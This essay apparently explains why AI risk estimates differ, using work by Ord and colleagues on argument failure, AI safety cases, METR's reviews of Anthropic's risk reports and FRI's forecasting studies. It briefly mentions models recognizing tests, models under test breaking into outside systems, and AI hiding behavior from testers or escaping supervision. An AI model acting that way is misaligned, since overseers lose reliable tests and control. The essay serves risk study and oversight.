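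The reviewer can ask herself the same question. Suppose she thinks she worries more about AI than others do because she happened to study with worried people, and that AI would be just as dangerous if she had studied elsewhere. By Hanson's argument, she should drop the extra worry. But if her fellow students taught her something about how AI works, that is evidence, and she can show it to the developer.

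Not everyone accepts pre-rationality. We all have to start from some beliefs, and discovering that luck played a part in them doesn't show that they are false. The argument also doesn't establish which prior is correct. If the developer and the reviewer accept it and agree on where their priors came from, they know that at least one of them has to change their prior, but not by how much.

### Whether these probabilities have any basis

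Narayanan and Kapoor (2024, reissued 2026) make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can try to justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction through AI has no suitable reference class. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that suitability is a matter of degree, since no reference class is perfect.

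Forecasters can also calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a theory. This is possible for asteroids because scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and politics.

That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which we might trust if they had a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can check a record for risks this small. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher under the logarithmic scoring rule.

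That number exaggerates the problem. The forecasters are answering different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if all the true probabilities were below 1%. So testing skill with small probabilities is laborious but possible. The harder problem is that someone who is good at forecasting coups and earthquakes may not be good at forecasting extinction, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

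Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people already make claims about the future without clear reference classes. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", which is such a claim, and a number makes it clearer. Her example in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, to which Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, about two weeks before it happened. This shows that a group's estimate of a fairly unusual event can respond sensibly to news, but one success doesn't prove much, and an invasion has far better precedents than extinction through AI.

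She also explains how people can use probabilities to find the source of a disagreement. For example, one person might put the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack then shut down the American power grid for a day, the first person, who had given this a 1% chance, would move to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%.

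The first person's figures are not quite consistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would give catastrophe a one in a thousand chance if it happened, must already give catastrophe at least a one in 100,000 chance. But the mistake supports her case for using numbers, because nobody would have found it if the person had said "negligible" and "somewhat more worried".

Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against a government that restricts people's freedom because a respected forecaster said "10%". They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think companies and other private decision makers may find them useful. The developer and the reviewer can compare their estimates without assuming that either is well founded, as long as both report honestly what they believe and what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that priors strongly influence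 these forecasts, because there is so little evidence that could change them, and few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament or the 2023 study. If that is right, the developer and the reviewer will often find that their estimates differ because their priors do.

### Unfamiliar arguments

An argument that one person knows and another has never heard can work like private evidence. If skeptics simply haven't heard the case for concern, showing it to them should change their estimates.

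*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey of 111 people who work or study in AI, about 10% of the 1,090 invited. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements about AI. They then read a randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again.

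The answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, and others as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Altogether, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that these risks are generally overstated.

Many knew little about the safety literature. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The survey's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.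 Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The correlation is weak evidence for that. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It also doesn't show what causes what. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worried, or worried people might be more likely to read about it.

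A third possibility is that the correlation mostly reflects the difference between safety researchers and everyone else. Safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. Suppose safety researchers were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. These two numbers are invented, but they would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity were unrelated to agreement within each group.

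The reading experiment used random assignment, which avoids this problem, so its results are more informative. It was in effect a small disclosure test for arguments. Three of the passages warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a comparison news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the news article.

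Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and reading a short passage doesn't make someone familiar with a field. But the skeptics in the 2023 study had weeks to consider the concerned group's arguments, and most remained skeptical. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers give low estimates, but a reviewer shouldn't assume it explains the developer's low estimate without first asking which arguments the developer has considered and why it rejected them.

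## Allowing for the chance that the argument itself is wrong

So far the developer and the reviewer have argued about the numbers inside each other's chains of steps. The developer's 0.4% comes from a safety model, and the whole model may be wrong, in which case correcting one of its four steps may not help much. The same goes for the argument behind the reviewer's 9%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. (The *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper in 2010.) If X is the catastrophe, and A is the claim that the argument behind a risk estimate is sound, then

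P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

People who calculate a risk usually publish only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Suppose they put it at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula, the failure term, is then one in a million, so the reader's P(X) is about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

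Even an argument that a catastrophe is impossible doesn't bring P(X) down to zero. It makes P(X|A) zero, but the failure term remains.

### Correcting a low figure and a high one

Suppose the developer accepts that there is a 10% chance that its safety model is unsound, and that the risk would be 5% in that case. Its estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.36% + 0.5% = 0.86%

The failure term accounts for 58% of the new total. If the developer improved its safeguards until the model implied no risk, the total would still be 0.5%. Halving the modelled risk would lower the total to 0.68%, while halving the chance that the model is unsound would lower it to 0.63%. So the developer might do more good by checking its model than by adding another safeguard.

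The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose a skeptic accepts that the risk is 9% if the reviewer's argument is sound but, like some of the skeptics in the 2023 study, distrusts long theoretical arguments. He gives this one a 20% chance of being sound and puts the risk at 0.1% otherwise. His estimate is 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 1.9%.

The corrected figure is a weighted average, so it lies between P(X|A) and P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues point out that the correction can raise or lower an estimate, but they concentrate on tiny estimates, which almost any alternative would raise. They say the correction hardly matters for larger estimates, and might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is almost certainly sound, but the skeptic's doubts reduce the reviewer's 9% by nearly four-fifths.

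The reviewer is also unsure of her argument. She thinks it is 90% likely to be sound and puts the risk at 3% if it isn't, which makes her overall estimate 8.4%. She and the skeptic can now swap estimates, as she and the developer did with the steps.

| | Skeptic's total | Reviewer's total |
|---|---|---|
| With their own estimates | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| With the other's chance that the argument is sound | 8.1% | 4.2% |
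| With the other's risk if it is unsound | 4.2% | 8.1% |

The first swap changes both totals the most, so P(A) is the main crux. Both accept the 9% if the argument is sound, so no step inside it is a crux, and they could discuss safeguards at length without narrowing their disagreement.

### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues test their approach on the fear that physics experiments could destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. In 1999, Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding stars to conclude that this risk was below two in a billion per year of operation. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and that any dangerous particles made there would eventually end up in stars and destroy them.

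Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

The safety case for the collider had a flaw. It rested partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held even though the argument was flawed. The formula needs P(X|not A) because a bad argument for safety doesn't make a system dangerous.

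The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was that it might create black holes. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against the danger, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests they wouldn't. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

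A second or third argument helps most when it relies on different assumptions. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is one in a million. But if all three rely on an assumption that has a one in a thousand chance of being false, the chance that all three are unsound is at least one in a thousand.

Physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A number that small has no practical effect on the total. Even if we replaced it with 10⁻²⁰, the total would depend almost entirely on the failure term.

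Ord and colleagues therefore asked how small the failure term would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the failure term would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the risk of disaster if it were unsound would have to be below 0.15%. These numbers are only illustrations, but Ord and colleagues could find no plausible combination that met the limit without substantial further argument. They concluded that the existing safety report shouldn't be treated as final.

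### Theory, model and calculation

It is hard to say how likely a whole argument is to be sound, so Ord and colleagues divide the question into three. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model of the particular case must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics often is even though it isn't exactly true. They assume that calculation errors have nothing to do with the other two kinds, so

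P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the developer is 95% confident in its theory, 96% confident in its model given the theory, and 99% confident in its calculations, P(A) is about 90%.

Each kind of failure has happened in serious work. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, without knowing that radioactivity heats it from within.

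A false theory can produce extreme probabilities. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* quotes a creationist who calculated that a living cell had one chance in 10 to the power of 4,478,296 of forming by chance, and concluded that God had made it. The arithmetic may well be right, but evolution doesn't require thousands of proteins to fall into place at random, so the number isn't evidence about how cells arose.

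METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports fit the same three categories. Anthropic miscounted a missing survey answer, which is close to a calculation error. The model behind Anthropic's argument about automated research left out the chance that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, as METR noted in May 2026. METR's worry that Opus 4.6 might recognize tests is more basic, because it casts doubt on the background theory that tests predict behavior.

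These problems differ greatly in importance. The developer could correct a miscounted answer in a minute, but if tests don't predict behavior, it would have to rethink most of its argument. Assumptions about containment matter just as much. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organizations' systems.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected several error rates to show that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for P(not A):

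- Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. A statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases when giving drugs, although lives depended on it.
- About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.
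- Audits of spreadsheets in real-world use found error rates of around 88%.

The highest of these rates is more than 10,000 times the lowest, largely because they measure different things. Most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, while many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Only flaws large enough to change the risk estimate matter to the developer and the reviewer, and none of these rates measures how common those flaws are.

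Rates from medicine also may not apply to AI. Ord and colleagues warn that rates may differ between fields, and suggest that errors may be less common in the hard sciences than in applied ones. Arguments about AI catastrophe concern systems that don't exist yet and depend on how governments and companies will behave. That is a reason to expect them to fail more often than arguments in physics, though nobody knows how much more.

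Records from safety engineering would be more relevant. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where careful safety assessments were badly wrong. They apply essentially the same formula to aircraft. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a new aircraft has at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and are sure that the chance is no worse than one in a thousand. They can then claim only that the chance of catastrophe on the next flight is at most about one in 100,000, a claim 10,000 times weaker than the original. Proving an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would hardly change this figure. Bishop and his colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly.

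METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports are a very small start on such a record for AI. In all three, METR found weaknesses in the argument but still agreed that the risk was low. This might mean that arguments for AI safety are often flawed but usually reach the right conclusion, at least for the models of 2025 and early 2026. But METR's agreement doesn't prove that the conclusions were right.

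*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that neither past cases nor a theory can support such figures. This objection is a more general reason for a low P(A), and anyone who uses it against the reviewer's 9% has to apply it to the developer's 0.4% too.

### The risk that remains if the argument fails

Estimating P(X|not A) is even harder. If the developer's model has a 10% chance of being unsound, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 0.36% (if P(X|not A) is 0) to 10.36% (if it is 1).

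Engineers sometimes use the upper end of this range. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows that if an expert has a doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the worst-case failure probability is x + y − xy. An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses can therefore guarantee only that the failure probability is at most about 1%. This bound is useful for avoiding excessive claims, but it is too pessimistic as a best estimate because it assumes that disaster is certain if the argument is wrong.

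The parties can get a more reasonable estimate by starting from their prior without the argument and adjusting it for what the flaw would reveal. A copying error in the developer's model might require no change to the prior, but if the developer's AI systems had been hiding their behavior from testers, the developer should raise the estimate considerably.

It is sometimes hard to estimate how much harm could follow if an argument is wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that a developer can deal with new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack by monitoring for them after release. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can assess attacks that nobody has thought of. But if the monitoring might be too slow, someone has to estimate the harm from those unknown attacks.

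Experience with a system can provide evidence of safety that holds even if part of the argument for its safety is wrong. In March 2026, METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In its 2025 review, METR became slightly less confident after disagreeing with one of Anthropic's claims, but it still thought the risk was low because of experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

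This kind of evidence accumulates slowly. In a 2024 example, Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and then need 1,000 uses without an accident to justify a limit of one in 10,000. Developers also keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a safe year with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

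Engineers have tried to calculate P(A) from the parts of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case for an AI system, the claim that its developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days.

This claim depended on seven judgments. With illustrative values, including 60% confidence that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day, multiplying the seven confidence levels gave an overall confidence of about 20%. Reaching 95% would have required about 99.3% confidence in each judgment, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard, and a full safety case has many more parts.

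Multiplying assumes that the judgments are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this penalizes thorough safety cases, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier proposed the method, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use. For example, when two claims support the same conclusion in different ways, adding the second should raise confidence. Their new method treats such cases separately. They also use a version of Ord and colleagues' formula to estimate how much a mistaken argument would add to the overall risk.

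It is unclear whether any such calculation works in practice. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed earlier methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found that the methods could produce implausible results. In one of their examples, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, a method averages two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% and gets 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although the weak claim is no stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since ten smaller pieces of evidence should each justify less confidence than the whole. They also check an argument's logic before assigning probabilities, and would reject one with a seriously weak claim at that stage.

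Models of AI catastrophe raise similar doubts. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model with several layers of protection between humanity and disaster. He argues that the probability of doom is higher than it first appears for someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another, because of how the layers relate to each other. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty and stresses the limits of such "linear" models. Two people could agree on the strength of every layer and still disagree about whether layers are the right way to describe the problem.

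The developer and the reviewer shouldn't expect to calculate P(A) precisely, but rough estimates are enough to reveal a large disagreement, such as one of them saying 90% and the other 20%.

### Figures that already include the correction

Someone who says "9%" may already have allowed for the chance that their argument is wrong. Correcting the figure again would count the same doubt twice.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's estimate "by my lights" from their estimate "all things considered". For example, someone's own reasoning might lead them to 80%, but they might settle on 60% after taking account of people who disagree. The essay recommends publishing the first figure so that others can combine it with their own without double counting, though a decision maker needs the second.

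If the reviewer's 9% already allowed for the chance that the argument is wrong, the argument itself would have to imply a risk of about 9.7%, given her 90% confidence in it and the 3% risk if it fails. In the invented example, each party's figure equals the product of their steps, which suggests that neither has made a separate allowance. Real people may have made one without noticing, perhaps by adjusting a step that felt too extreme, so it is safer to ask them.

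Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper could be wrong, so they apply the correction to it too. In their example, even with a 90% chance that we should take published risk estimates at face value, the estimate would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million. This doubt matters more for larger estimates. If the developer gave the correction only a 10% chance of being right, its estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 0.45%, rather than to 0.86%.

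A related complaint is that if we can never rule out an unknown flaw, we shouldn't dare to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. These possibilities cancel out for the pencil but not for AI, where people on both sides can describe how a disaster might happen.

### Asking the parties

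To find out whether the soundness of an argument is the crux, the developer and the reviewer can each answer these questions about both arguments:

1. How likely is the argument to be sound?
2. How likely is the catastrophe if it isn't?
3. What would show that it is unsound?

The developer and the reviewer first need to agree on what "unsound" means. Otherwise, the developer might count only errors in the argument's calculations, while the reviewer counts every route to disaster that the argument omits. A workable definition is that the argument has a flaw serious enough that they would stop using its figure if they knew about it.

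If one party answers "100%" to the first question, the other can ask how many of a hundred equally convincing arguments would turn out to have a serious flaw. They then calculate their totals and swap answers, as the skeptic and the reviewer did. If swapping P(A) changes the totals more than swapping any step does, they should stop discussing the steps and examine the argument as a whole.

They can use their answers to the third question to decide where to look. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an argument correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. If the developer's model implies about two minor safeguard failures a year but staff record twenty, the model is probably unsound, and the developer can learn this before a catastrophe happens. The reviewer should make a similar prediction. If her argument implies that capable AI systems will often try to escape supervision,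 she should say how often, and how few attempts would make her abandon the argument.

Some of the people looking for flaws should want to find them. Ord and colleagues recommend a "red" team that tries to demonstrate a danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively, with each criticizing the other's work. Barrett and colleagues want some of the critics to come from outside the company. The two sides also need enough time to answer each other. Anthropic's team largely agreed with the reviewers of its 2025 report, but thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the remaining disagreements.

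## Running an adversarial collaboration

A developer and a reviewer can argue for months, each answering the other's weakest points, and still not know why their estimates differ. Adversarial collaboration is a way to avoid this. Under the usual rules, which Rosenberg and colleagues summarize, each side shows that it can state the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree in advance what kinds of data would move each towards the other. A neutral moderator often enforces the rules, and in the strictest version a summary isn't finished until the people whose view it describes accept it.

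### Where the method comes from

The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published a well-known early adversarial collaboration in 2001. People sometimes judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether this error disappears when a question asks "how many people out of 100?" instead of "how probable?". They designed the experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter. In the 1980s, two researchers with conflicting results about goal setting had already designed joint experiments to find out why they disagreed.

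In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked researchers who had tried the method how it went. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects took part. Most found the work harder than usual, often because the two sides had to agree on definitions and methods. But serious conflicts were rare, and most thought the results were better than in their other projects. When asked whether anyone had changed their mind, 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One researcher wrote that people don't seem to change their minds much, but do become a little more open.

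These answers are probably too positive, because everyone who took part had finished or nearly finished a project, and nobody who had given up on one replied.

The researchers in these projects also had a great advantage over people who argue about AI catastrophe, because they could run an experiment. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about how people judge groups of faces. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models sorted the competing claims and suggested experiments, and the researchers improved the designs and ran two. The experiments found that people do overestimate more in that case, and once both camps had seen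 the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

No experiment can show whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. People who disagree about it can agree on earlier signs to wait for, but they have to finish most of their collaboration without any results.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI first brought the two sides together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, reports 169 forecasters and four stages of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median estimates of the probability of extinction through AI remained far apart, at 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

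Several people thought the tournament hadn't given persuasion a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted that he had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain why he thought it was underhyped. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw discussion in the teams fade over the months.

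If these critics were right, the two sides should come closer when well-chosen people have more time and better support. FRI designed the 2023 collaboration partly to test this.

### How the 2023 collaboration worked

The study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from the tournament's participants. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate.

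For the concerned group, the researchers wanted 11 people who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. They then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, at research organizations such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several members of this group also had good public forecasting records.

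FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked the full 80 hours, while the median concerned participant worked 31. As extra preparation, FRI asked the skeptics to read a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues that this may be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy.

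Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, and a few pairs talked on their own.

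Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked participants to spend ten minutes on each. They also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. Participants also proposed changes to how the researchers interpreted the disagreement.

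### How far the forecasts moved

| Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. In log-odds, the gap shrank by only 8%, from 2.52 to 2.32, and about two-fifths of that came from the tiny rise in the skeptics' median.

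The skeptics' mean forecast fell while their median rose, so the results don't show that they became more worried. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

Three of those six cited the political response to AI, which was growing after the release of GPT-4. One of these three, though, had mainly thought harder about regulation, perhaps because of the project. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had given more weight to takeovers without extinction, and one gave no reason.

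The discussions may therefore have had even less influence than the small changes suggest. To measure their influence, FRI would have needed a comparison group of people with similar views who gave forecasts in April and again in June without talking to anyone from the other side. If that group's forecasts had also fallen from 25% to 20%, the news would be the likely explanation.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the study, published in *Risk Analysis*. The subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration in the original report to only its "limits", which seems fair.

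### Whether each side understood the other

Misunderstanding is the most hopeful cause of a lasting disagreement, because better explanations could resolve it. To test for it, the researchers asked all participants at the end of the study for the three best arguments on each side. They could then compare the skeptics' arguments for their own view with the arguments the concerned group gave for that view, and vice versa.

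The skeptics' own arguments fell into six groups:

- Many things would have to go wrong in a short time.
- It is hard to kill everyone.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
- Little evidence shows that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people.
- People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control.
- The year 2100 is too soon.

The concerned group's summary covered the first three and the fifth. It had no separate entry for the other two, although one person mentioned that an AI would probably have to want everyone dead.

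The skeptics were slightly better at summarizing the other side's arguments. The concerned group argued that progress is fast, that alignment is hard, that AI systems will probably seek resources and power whatever their final goals, that past frequencies are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, and that competition makes developers careless. The skeptics listed all five. Blake, a skeptic, wrote part of the summary in the voice of an irritated opponent, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness."

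The skeptics left out the default-failure argument, that humanity's *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader pointed this out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The omission could be important, but only one concerned participant, Yael, seems to have made that argument in the survey, so the skeptics may have chosen three others they had heard more often.

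The test was also easier to pass than the method's rules require. The researchers themselves judged that the summaries matched, instead of asking participants whether the other side had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides commented that the others had misunderstood them or had their facts wrong.

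Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their report's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. The participants' summaries of the other side's arguments show only that most people knew what those arguments were. A harder test would mix the skeptics' own arguments with the concerned group's versions of them, remove the names, and ask the skeptics which ones skeptics wrote. If they couldn't tell, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation.

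### Disagreements that go beyond AI

If the two groups understood each other and still disagreed, they may have been reasoning from different starting points. Rosenberg and colleagues discuss this as their fourth hypothesis and support it with what participants wrote and said rather than a separate test.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. They expected the world to change slowly, because companies take years to adopt a new technology and people hold on to the old one. The concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that humanity would keep living safely beside something more intelligent. They pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans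 arrived.

This is a disagreement about reference classes, and facts can bear on it. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they learned more about the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. A developer and a reviewer who suspect they have different worldviews should therefore write down the historical cases they have in mind, since one of them may be wrong about a case.

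The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments. Like Blake, other skeptics doubted that events would follow the concerned group's theories. Gus, for example, had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be wary of them. The two sides also disagreed about whether the case for concern was a long chain of reasoning or a short one. Wesley, from the concerned group, denied that it was complicated. In Wesley's view, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be getting closer, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

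The two groups also trusted different people. Participants considered how their views would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group would have become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so it would depend on why they had changed their minds. The skeptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, and doubt that they simply meant to follow their friends.

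Readers of FRI's summary disputed the word "worldview". One objected that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only this one. If it is only this one, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another thought the groups argued differently because of the positions they held. Skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a theoretical explanation of why it will come. On that view, the same people might swap styles of argument on a different subject.

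A third reader accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. This reader also thought the arguments' failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records was an extremely strong sign that they were weak. This second claim is too strong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, which stayed open for 214 days on average in one large comparison, and Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. The skeptics' doubts should count for something, but their records don't show that they can recognize a good argument about 2100.

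Researchers could fairly easily find out which reader is right about the concerned group. They could ask the same 22 people about several subjects unrelated to AI, including some where precedent supports the concerned group's view, and see who relies on theory. FRI lists a study of this kind among its ideas for future work.

### How much 22 people can show

The researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the distance between the medians doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The study also doesn't show how well discussion would work for people with less extreme views, who might be easier to persuade. The selection wasn't perfect, since one skeptic began at 3% and one concerned participant at 4%.

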